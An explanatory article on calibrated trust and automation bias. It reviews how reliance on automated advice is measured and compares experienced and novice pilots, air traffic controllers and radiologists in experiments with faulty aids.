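# Professional background and calibrated trust in automated systems

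## What is calibrated trust, and how can it be compared between professions?

Trust in an automated system is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability, both across systems and from case to case. The idea comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. It applies wherever a person supervises a machine that is usually right, such as a pilot watching an autopilot, a radiologist reading a mammogram next to a program's score for it, or a programmer reviewing code that an AI model wrote. People err both by following the system when it is wrong and by overruling it when it is right. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls human oversight essential in some safety-critical applications, but lists automation bias, the use of a system's output in place of one's own checking, among the limits of that oversight.

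Several kinds of experience could improve a person's judgement about when to follow a machine. A senior radiologist has seen more tumours than a junior one, a machine-learning engineer has seen more models fail than a nurse has, and an airline captain may have spent thousands of hours with the same autopilot. Whether such experience does improve judgement is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what researchers measure.

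### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, whether that is accepting, checking or overriding the output. Beliefs about a system influence trust, and trust influences the intention to rely on the system, but a person can act on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator who trusts an automatic controller may still not use it because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

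Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank adviser. A client may take advice from an adviser they distrust because it seems the best option, or reject a particular recommendation from an adviser they generally trust.

People's attitudes toward an automated system only partly predict how they act on its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings of how far they relied on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its recommendations at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18 percent of the variation. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which radiologists rated AI advice as lower in quality but still relied on it. A survey that finds doctors more sceptical of AI than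 the public therefore does not show which group follows wrong advice more often.

### Misuse, disuse and calibration

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two errors in how people use automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so reduced any benefit the controllers offered.

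According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand, and an alarm catches it every time but also goes off on one in a hundred flights without the fault. Over a thousand flights, crews hear roughly eleven alarms, ten of them false. Crews who distrust this alarm are judging it accurately, even though ignoring it is dangerous.

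Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. They also define resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust differs between better and worse systems. A radiologist who trusts a program that is right 70 percent of the time almost as much as one that is right 95 percent of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A pilot might trust an autopilot to hold altitude but watch it closely during the approach, or trust it less while a sensor is giving odd readings.

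Judging case by case whether to trust a system helps only when some of its errors are recognisable. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can identify, from random errors, which have none. If all of a system's errors are random, the best policy is to always follow the system if it is more accurate on average than the person, and never follow it if it is less accurate. We would expect a professional background to help people recognise systematic errors.

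### Automation bias and complacency

The term automation bias comes from cockpit simulator experiments in the 1990s and covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a system's wrong advice although other available evidence contradicts it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot flying on autopilot fails to notice a drift in altitude that the altimeter shows.

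Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, stress that a person shows automation bias only if contrary evidence was within their reach. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction shows automation bias if the instruments disagree with it, but not if no contrary evidence is available. On their account, evidence is within reach if a person with the expertise proper to the role, making their best effort, could recognise it as contradictory. This complicates comparisons between professions. An X-ray that contradicts a program's diagnosis is contrary evidence for a radiologist, but a layperson who cannot read X-rays and follows the program shows ignorance more than bias.

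Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, usually while busy with other tasks. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks to do and when their shift is ending. Researchers disagree about whether complacency differs from automation bias, and Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably.

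Jovchevski and colleagues instead propose dividing automation bias by what the person did with the contrary evidence. They call it weak automation bias if the person never looked at the evidence, and strong automation bias if the person saw it but still deferred to the system.

Their example of the weak form is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions in a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3 percent and commission errors by 65.8 percent compared with no advice. Students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

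Rosbach and colleagues had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, both alone and with AI help. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with a conflicting one from the AI. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and made a correct one wrong in 38.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that outcomes determine whether trust is calibrated, and that a person's confidence in their own judgement is only one cause of that trust. This is their answer to a sceptic who might say that deferring is sensible for anyone unsure of their own estimate, so strong automation bias hardly exists. They imagine a loan officer who doubts his own favourable view of an applicant with irregular income. He knows that the scoring system learned from data with few such applicants, but he defers to it because it has usually served him well.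 His lack of confidence does not make that reasonable. The example supports their point about the concept, but it is less persuasive about the pathologists. To judge whether they deferred too readily, we also need to know about the cases where they disagreed with the system and kept their own judgement, and how those cases turned out.

The distinction matters for expertise because specialists gain nothing from being able to read the evidence if they don't look at it. Those who look and see that the system is wrong must still trust their own reading enough to act on it.

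### What a professional background consists of

Job titles such as "doctor" and "pilot" combine at least four things. Domain expertise is knowledge and skill in the subject the system gives advice on, such as reading mammograms. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, whatever the subject. Practice is time spent with the particular system, including seeing it go wrong. Responsibility is having to answer for the result. A cardiologist trying a new diagnostic program has expertise and responsibility but no practice with it, and perhaps little AI literacy. An engineer who has tested the same program for a year may know exactly where it fails but be unable to read a heart trace.

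None of the four has an obvious direction of effect. Domain expertise can help people spot an error, but it can also give them reasons to dismiss good advice. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that people with more AI literacy expected an AI to be more accurate before they had seen it do anything, although AI literacy might be expected to make people wary.

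The same experiment suggests that people learn slowly from practice. Its 240 participants made 30 decisions each while using one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Their beliefs about its accuracy moved in the right direction, but at roughly half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Beliefs also carried over between tasks, even though the AI's accuracy differed from task to task. A belief ten points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief three to four points higher in the next. Practice with a general-purpose system on one kind of work can therefore mislead people about its accuracy on another.

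Findings on responsibility conflict. *Check the box!* cites flight simulations in which responsibility for overall performance or for accurate decisions reduced automation bias. Romeo and Conti report that, in a personnel selection study by Kupfer and colleagues, stressing responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly people verified an AI's recommendations.

Most studies vary only one of the four parts and do not control the others. Lee and See mention a comparison by Riley in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, which they attribute to the pilots' familiarity with automation. Familiarity may explain the difference, but pilots also know more about flying and are used to being responsible for a flight, and comparing the two groups cannot show which of these mattered. Greater reliance also does not show better calibration unless it is compared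 with how often the automation was right.

### How researchers measure reliance

The most direct method is to give participants advice on a set of cases, make some of it wrong, and count how often they follow the wrong advice. Agreement with wrong recommendations was the most common measure of automation bias in the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed.

Other measures track how far people move toward the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found two such measures, each used in eight studies. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moved divided by the distance from their first estimate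 to the advice. A pathologist who first estimates 40 percent tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of one half. None of these three measures accounts for whether the advice was right, so someone who switches every time gets the top score however accurate the aid is.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, does take account of it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of an AI system as a task of this kind: the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong, and the cues must be both accessible and noticeable to that person. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to taking advice. Let H be the share of right advice that a person accepts, F the share of wrong advice that the person accepts, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the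 normal curve. Then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Response bias is a person's general tendency to accept or reject advice, and it is negative for people who tend to accept and positive for people who tend to reject. Suppose one supervisor accepts 90 percent of right advice and 50 percent of wrong advice, while a colleague accepts 50 percent of right advice and 10 percent of wrong advice. Both have a sensitivity of 1.28, so they are equally able to tell right advice from wrong, but their biases are −0.64 and +0.64. With an aid that is right in 80 of 100 cases, the accepting supervisor responds correctly in 82 cases (72 right pieces of advice accepted and 10 wrong ones rejected) and the rejecting supervisor in 58. With an aid that is right in only 20 of 100 cases, the accepting supervisor responds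 correctly in 58 cases and the rejecting supervisor in 82.

*Beyond AI advice* reaches a similar result with its own model. A bias toward accepting the AI's advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate, and a neutral stance is best when the two are about equally accurate. Calibrated trust therefore requires both a bias that shifts with the system's reliability and sensitivity from case to case. Overall accuracy can conceal both, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures of performance and agreement don't detect when a design has changed how much evidence people require before deciding.

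Schemmer and colleagues instead start from what the person would have done alone. Participants answer, see the advice, and answer again. The first answer, the advice, and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues use only the four in which the first answer and the advice disagree, because when they agree, nothing shows whom the person relied on.

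| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person adopts right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person sticks to an error |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person withstands wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person gives way to wrong advice |

Two shares follow from the table:

relative AI reliance = adopts ÷ (adopts + sticks)

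relative self-reliance = withstands ÷ (withstands + gives way)

A person who always switches to the advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and a person who never switches scores the reverse. A person who switches only when the advice is right scores 1 on both. Reporting only one score can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that showed similar examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The margins of error were wide, from under 1 percent to about 33 percent for the gain in relative AI reliance.

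### Why accuracy under wrong advice misleads

Suppose an aid is wrong in 20 of 100 cases. Working alone, a novice would get 12 of those 20 right and a specialist would get 16. After seeing the wrong advice, each keeps half of their right answers, so the novice ends with 6 correct and the specialist with 8.

In this example, the specialist and the novice resist wrong advice equally well. Relative self-reliance is one half for each, since the novice kept 6 of 12 right answers and the specialist kept 8 of 16. Other measures give different results. Accuracy under wrong advice is 40 percent for the specialist and 30 percent for the novice, which may lead an experimenter to conclude that specialists resist bad advice better, but the difference comes from what the specialist knew before receiving advice. Counting the right answers lost to wrong advice makes the specialist look worse, with 8 lost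 against the novice's 6. Accuracy can also hide a weakness, because a specialist who kept only 6 of the 16 right answers would be as accurate as the novice despite following wrong advice more often.

The 80 cases in which the aid is right matter too. Suppose the novice would have been wrong alone in 32 of them and accepts the aid's correction in 24, while the specialist would have been wrong in 16 and accepts it in 8. Assume also that both keep any right answer that the aid confirms. Over all 100 cases, the novice goes from 60 correct alone to 78 with the aid, while the specialist stays at 80. The specialist still has the higher total, despite gaining nothing from the aid. According to *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023), researchers often conflate how people rely on advice with how good their decisions are. This example shows that the two can differ greatly.

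Schemmer's pair also has weaknesses. The specialist's 16 cases include some that the novice could not solve, and these are probably harder, so the two shares measure resistance on different sets of cases. Comparing the specialist and the novice only on cases that both got right at first would help.

A larger problem is that asking for a first answer changes behaviour. Romeo and Conti describe work by Buçinca and colleagues, who used this procedure as one of several remedies for over-reliance and found that such remedies reduced it. They also describe an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the AI's suggestion before judging the case themselves were more likely to go along with its errors. Resistance may therefore be higher in the laboratory than in a workplace where the advice arrives with the case. The procedure is also little use for measuring weak automation bias,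 because participants who have just answered a case have already had to look at it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks formal statistical grounding and can lead to contradictions. One difficulty is that the definition depends on hindsight. A doctor who overrules an aid on good evidence and turns out to be wrong counts as under-relying on it, even if nobody with the same evidence should have decided differently.

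### What the systematic reviews say about expertise

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) screened 13,821 papers and kept 74, with a focus on healthcare. Pooled results showed that wrong advice from clinical decision support raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. User characteristics that altered the bias included experience with the specific task, cognitive style, trust and confidence. According to Romeo and Conti, the review found that experience may reduce over-reliance, though experienced users still show it.

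Their own review covers 35 experiments from 2015 to 2025 with 19,774 participants, and 11 of the experiments were in healthcare. They draw a firmer conclusion, calling professional experience and domain expertise the most protective factors, but the studies they collected are less uniform. Keding and Meissner found that 150 senior executives choosing research investments made better decisions with AI advice but also overestimated its reliability. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists made more commission errors than experienced ones, while omission errors were similar at every level. Three studies, including one of police officers and one of mental health practitioners, found no automation bias. Participants in those three studies tended to accept advice that matched what they already thought and to doubt advice that did not.

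Romeo and Conti suggest that domain expertise and knowledge of AI interact, each with its own biases, which would explain some of the disagreement. The measures used probably explain some more of it. If studies usually measure agreement with wrong advice, part of the protection credited to expertise may be the head start that the specialist had in the worked example. Treating complacency and automation bias as one thing also obscures results like those of Dratsch and colleagues, where experience helped against one type of error but did little against the other.

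A review's findings also depend on which studies it includes. Romeo and Conti excluded conference papers, as well as work on trust calibration that did not address automation bias, and they acknowledge that their search missed relevant studies. Much of the research using Schemmer's pair of measures appears at human-computer interaction conferences, where Raees and Papangelis found most of their studies. Ten of their 22 experiments measured relative AI reliance, but 20 of the 22 recruited laypeople or crowd workers. The experiments best able to separate knowledge from reliance have therefore seldom included professionals.

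## Do trained pilots catch automation errors that novices miss?

In experiments with faulty automation, both professional pilots and students followed wrong advice and missed problems that the automation did not flag. Almost all of these experiments tested only pilots or only students, so they don't show whether pilots are less susceptible to this automation bias than novices.

### Students with an imperfect aid

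In the late 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how an automated aid changes what people notice. In an experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, 80 undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights at a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half worked from the map and gauges alone, and the other half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

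Over the eight flights, 100 events needed attention. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. Both groups had the same events on the same instruments, so having the aid must have made students less watchful. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one of them. Twenty-three percent followed all six.

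The aid still improved performance overall. Aided students responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for unaided students, because the aid helped a good deal on the events it handled correctly. But the aided students did hardly better as a group than someone who always obeyed the aid without checking the gauges, who would have scored 88, even though their instruments were perfectly accurate.

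Participants relied on the aid too much, even though they trusted it less than its accuracy warranted. On average they estimated that it announced about 81 percent of events and that about 82 percent of its instructions were right, when the true figure for both was 94 percent. Anyone who expects nearly one instruction in five to be wrong has good reason to check the gauges, but checking took effort and the joystick task needed constant attention.

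Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid's instructions were wrong obeyed fewer wrong instructions (r = −0.44). Skitka's text describes this as a link between greater perceived reliability and fewer errors, but the students were estimating the share of failures, so the correlation links lower perceived reliability to fewer errors. It also doesn't show that doubt made students careful, since students who checked more would have discovered more failures. The strongest correlation was between obeying wrong instructions and feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring (r = 0.66). Students who felt this more strongly also missed more unannounced events (r = 0.44).

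### A false fire alarm in the cockpit

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a comparable experiment with professional pilots in 1998. The pilots normally flew aircraft with glass cockpits, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. They made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and the automation failed in ways they could detect by checking other instruments. Wood (2004), in *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation*, a review for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, reports that pilots in studies of this kind erred 55 percent of the time when the automation was wrong and correct information was available.

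In one scenario, the engine indication and crew alerting system, which monitors the aircraft and warns of faults, falsely reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Wood reports that 19 out of 20 experienced crews did so without any other sign of fire.

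Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine without the confirmation they considered necessary. In a questionnaire after the flight, they answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They thereby rejected a possible defence of their decision, that shutting down a healthy engine may be the safer mistake because an airliner can fly with one engine off, while ignoring a real fire could kill everyone on board.

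Pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had never appeared, such as a second fire indicator. This makes it hard to tell whether their automation bias was weak (they never looked at the other indicators) or strong (they looked but deferred to the alert). Wood notes the same problem in accident investigations, which often depend on what crews recall. At least some pilots showed the strong form, because they acknowledged that the automation was not doing what they expected and were still reluctant to correct it.

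The false alarm showed only how pilots behave with automation. Aviation Today also mentions a study by other researchers in which 75 percent of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the state of the aircraft shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of pilots who used traditional paper checklists. Professional pilots, like the students, seem to have behaved differently because of the aid.

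### How experience helps and how it can mislead

Pilots practise engine fires many times in simulators. Wood suggests that this practice can lead to error, because people under pressure match the situation to a familiar pattern and then follow the procedure that goes with it. The crews decided to shut down the engine without establishing that there was a fire, then carefully verified that they were shutting down the correct one, as the procedure required.

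Wood describes a review of 230 incident reports that fits this account. Crews handled malfunctions classed as emergencies with well-developed procedures that they had often rehearsed. For less dramatic faults the procedures were vaguer, so crews had to reason their way to a solution, which took longer and probably reduced their awareness of the wider situation somewhat. Automation failures can be unrehearsed faults like these. Wood's example is the 1990 crash of an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 at Bangalore, where the automation behaved in a way the crew did not expect, though it had not broken down. The crew noticed the problem too late to avoid hitting the ground.

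Mosier argues in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that high-technology settings require people to shift from intuition toward analysis. A pilot flying by hand can often judge from experience whether an approach feels right, but one supervising a flight computer has to work out whether the readings, selected mode and planned route are consistent with one another. Thousands of flight hours may sharpen a pilot's intuition without doing much to improve the ability to spot such inconsistencies.

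Knowing how to fly is also different from knowing how the automation works. Wood cites studies from 1989 to 1994 in which pilots used the flight management system competently in normal operation but had gaps in their understanding of it. These gaps showed in unusual situations when time was short, and pilots did not always know they had them. In the terms of the previous section, these pilots had domain expertise and practice with the system but lacked some of the system knowledge they needed when it behaved unexpectedly.

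Experience did help in one respect, because pilots were more likely to notice a failure that threatened the flight than a minor one. For example, they noticed that the aircraft had failed to level off at the right altitude more often than they noticed an error involving a radio call during the cruise. Domain expertise might be expected to help in this way, since a person who knows which faults are dangerous can watch for those first. The overall figure of 55 percent may also make pilots look worse than they are, if many of the failures they missed were harmless. But this doesn't explain the engine fire, which is about as serious as a fault can be.

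Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference to their errors. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, in line with the correlations found among students. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

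### Does a second person help?

Airliners have two pilots, and each is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. To test whether this works against automation bias, Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students; 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. The tasks and the aid were similar to those in the first experiment. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

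Students working in pairs did not do measurably better than students working alone. On average, the students missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. If two students watched independently and each missed 30 percent of events, both would miss the same event only 9 percent of the time. The students in a pair evidently did not watch independently, perhaps because each left some of the checking to the other or to the aid. Psychologists call making less effort in a group "social loafing", and Aviation Today describes the view that it also occurs when one member of the group is a computer.

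The experiment also compared three kinds of instruction. One group of students was told that they could check the aid against the gauges, and another that they must. A third group was told that they must check and was also taught about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to prevent them. This group followed an average of 2.59 wrong directions from the aid, compared with 3.31 for students told only that they must check and 3.84 for those told that they could. None of the instructions reduced the number of missed events. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages affected neither kind of error.

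Mosier and colleagues ran a parallel experiment at NASA with crews of professional pilots. Training did not reduce their omission errors either, whether it covered automation bias or told them to verify the automation, and neither did display prompts. Skitka concludes that automation bias persists in two-person crews of pilots as well as students. However, the NASA experiment had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so a second pilot might still reduce the errors without eliminating them. Professional crews also train to divide up tasks and challenge each other, unlike pairs of students recruited for course credit.

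### Why people stop watching reliable automation

Earlier work on complacency probably explains the missed events in these experiments. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had non-pilots carry out several flight tasks at once. Participants did some of the tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines and occasionally failed to deal with a fault. They had to notice these failures. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

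Participants detected 33 percent of the failures when the automation's reliability was constant and 82 percent when it varied. When monitoring the system was their only task, they detected nearly all of them. They could therefore recognise failures, but missed them when they moved their attention to other tasks that visibly needed it. Wood adds that detection under constant reliability stayed poor even after a catastrophic failure, and that training did not significantly change this.

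A person with three tasks has to neglect something, and it is sensible to neglect the one that usually works without help. A low detection rate therefore does not prove complacency, because the person may have missed failures despite checking often enough. The low rate is still worrying, since a missed failure is equally dangerous whether or not the operator is to blame.

The result is also a reason to doubt that practice protects pilots. Airliner automation is far more reliable than the systems in these experiments, and its reliability rarely changes visibly. A pilot with 10,000 hours has mostly seen the automation work, and people in the laboratory stopped watching under those same conditions. Wood concludes that the high reliability of cockpit automation makes it harder to monitor.

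Air traffic controllers show a similar problem. In a 2005 study by Metzger and Parasuraman, controllers used an aid that predicted when aircraft would come too close together. When the aid failed to flag such a conflict, they were worse at detecting it than when they worked without the aid. Because the controllers were professionals who could do the task manually, this study is closer to Skitka's first experiment than most of the pilot studies are.

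### What pilots can still do without automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how well airline pilots could identify a problem and take over once they noticed that something was wrong. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of 17,844 hours of flying experience, flew a simulator of that aircraft with different amounts of automation. A second pilot, who worked with the experimenters, carried out routine tasks on request but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

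The pilots still followed their assigned course almost without error during arrivals, even with both the autopilot and the flight director switched off. The flight director is a display that calculates which control movements the pilot should make. Only two of the 16 practised flying without these systems at least sometimes, so their manual flying skill had survived with little use. After abandoning a landing, they strayed from their assigned speed more often with the flight director (12 of 32 cases) than without it (two of 32).

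The 16 pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and deciding on the next navigation step. None of them still practised navigating with the older radio equipment. When they had to use it, they missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in five of 32 cases, and the average error in those five was 4,686 feet.

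Casner and colleagues also tested whether the pilots would notice a fault without a warning. They secretly disabled the alerts for instrument failures and then introduced three failures. In two, only the pilot's own heading indicator or altimeter was wrong, so pilots could detect the fault by comparing it with the other instruments in the cockpit. In the third, every airspeed reading was wrong in the same way, so pilots had to recognise that the readings made no sense given what else they knew about the flight. In Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014), Casner says that the pilots were fairly good at noticing problems but less good at working out their causes.

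Casner's result is more encouraging than the one from the false fire alarm, but his pilots only had to notice that an instrument looked odd, since no computer displayed a wrong diagnosis. In the fire scenario, pilots had to resist an explicit warning. Experience may help pilots more with noticing an odd instrument than with resisting a false warning.

The pilots' attention followed the same pattern as in the complacency experiments. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked them what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20.0 percent of the time, compared with 6.9 percent when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots' performance on the cognitive tasks was associated with how often their minds wandered while the automation was on. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they actively follow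 what the automation is doing. The study tested each pilot in a single day, so it could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Its sample of 16 pilots was also small, though John Hansman of MIT told Inside Science that the size was reasonable given the cost of realistic simulator studies.

### Are pilots less affected than novices?

In a 2010 review of complacency and automation bias, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both affect experts as well as novices, and that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent them. The experiments above support the claim that experts are affected, but they are much weaker evidence on whether experts are affected as much as novices, because testing that requires giving both groups the same task.

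| Experiment | Participants | Compared people with and without the aid? | Gave professionals and novices the same task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka's monitoring aid | Students | Yes | No |
| False fire alarm | Pilots | No | No |
| Paper and automatic checklists | Pilots | Yes | No |
| Constant and variable reliability | Non-pilots | No | No |
| Conflict-prediction aid | Controllers | Yes | No |
| Riley's choice of manual or automatic control | Pilots and students | No, participants chose | Yes |

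The error rates from the separate experiments do not show whether students and pilots are equally susceptible, because their tasks differed. Aided students, who watched four gauges on a desktop computer, missed 41 percent of unannounced events and obeyed 65 percent of wrong instructions. Pilots, who managed a simulated airliner, erred on 55 percent of occasions. If the pilots' automation failures were harder to detect, an equal error rate would mean that the pilots were better at catching them.

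The false fire alarm result is somewhat stronger evidence because 19 of the 20 experienced crews made an error, so experience cannot have protected many of them, regardless of how novices would have done. But the result covers only one well-rehearsed emergency, announced by a normally reliable system. Pilots may do better with faults that are unfamiliar or announced less forcefully.

Riley's experiment, in which pilots relied on automation more than students did, is the only one in the table that compared the groups directly. The task was a simple computer exercise unrelated to flying, which made it fair to both groups but kept the pilots from using what they knew about aircraft. The experiment therefore shows something about the habits pilots bring to automation, but very little about whether their knowledge helps them catch its mistakes.

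Professionals are hard to compare with complete novices because a task simple enough for a novice leaves out much of the expertise, and a novice cannot do a realistic task at all. A layperson in a 747 cockpit would not notice that signs of fire were missing, because they would not know what the signs were. A better comparison would use people who can all read the instruments but differ in experience, such as trainees with a few hundred flight hours and captains with many thousands. Researchers could give both groups the same failures with and without automation, and see whether automation reduces correct responses less among the captains than among the trainees.

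*Investigating Young Pilots' Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation* (Bender, Hayden and two colleagues, 2025) provides some background for such a study through interviews with seven trainee pilots and four instructors, all aged 19 to 27. The instructors described trainees who relied too much on automation and thought they could "sit back and relax" once it was on. The instructors disagreed about how much time to spend teaching automation, and trainees described their instruction as inconsistent. The trainees nevertheless felt prepared to take over, and six of the seven said they would disconnect the automation and fly by hand if they had difficulty with it. Their answers may not predict what they would do in flight, since the experienced pilots who shut down a healthy engine also gave the right answer on a questionnaire.

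## Do senior doctors resist wrong advice better than junior ones?

Experienced radiologists followed wrong advice less often than beginners in the few small experiments that compared them, but they still followed a good deal of it. In a larger study, years of experience did not predict which radiologists an AI system helped.

Medicine allows a comparison between junior and senior professionals that is mostly missing from aviation. A resident (a doctor still training in a specialty) and a specialist with ten years' experience can read the same scans with the same advice. Both can also see evidence that the advice is wrong, which a layperson often could not.

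### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. A higher category generally means a stronger suspicion of cancer, which helps doctors decide whether to reassure the patient, check again later or take a biopsy. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

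The table shows how often each group chose the right category. The experience figures, from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, are the average time each group had spent reading mammograms.

| Readers | Average experience | Right category after a right suggestion | Right category after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
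| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Out of 12 mammograms with a wrong AI suggestion, a very experienced radiologist typically got five or six right, and an inexperienced one two or three. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch calls it surprising that even highly experienced radiologists were affected.

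The beginners' accuracy was almost 80 percent when the suggestion was right and about 60 points lower when it was wrong. Nobody read the mammograms unaided, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged, so the study doesn't show how accurate the beginners would have been without suggestions. The right suggestions probably raised their accuracy well above that level, since radiologists with five months' experience would not normally come within three points of colleagues with 11 years. Wrong suggestions therefore probably lowered their accuracy by less than the 60 points the table implies, but how much less is unknown.

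As with the specialist and the novice in the first section, we can't easily tell whether the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better or simply knew more without knowing how each group would have done alone. If the very experienced radiologists would have got 75 percent of the 12 mammograms right alone and the beginners 33 percent, each group kept about 60 percent of its right answers, so the two were equally resistant. If the beginners would instead have got 50 percent right alone, they kept only 40 percent of their right answers and were less resistant.

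Sensitivity, a measure from signal detection theory that compares how often a person accepts right and wrong advice, can be calculated without a baseline. All three groups accepted about 80 percent of the right suggestions. If we count every error after a wrong suggestion as acceptance, the beginners also accepted about 80 percent of the wrong ones, so their sensitivity was roughly zero. It was about 0.2 for the moderately experienced group and 0.8 for the very experienced group. These are minimum figures, because some radiologists may have chosen a wrong category other than the one suggested. They indicate that the most experienced group was better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but not that it was less inclined to defer, because knowing more about mammograms also raises sensitivity.

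Inexperienced radiologists may have deferred because they trusted the system more than themselves. According to Diagnostic Imaging, they gave the system's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own BI-RADS ratings a two. Given those beliefs, following the system was reasonable. But they overrated the system, which was right on only 28 of the last 40 mammograms. Skitka's students, by contrast, underrated their aid and still relied on it too much.

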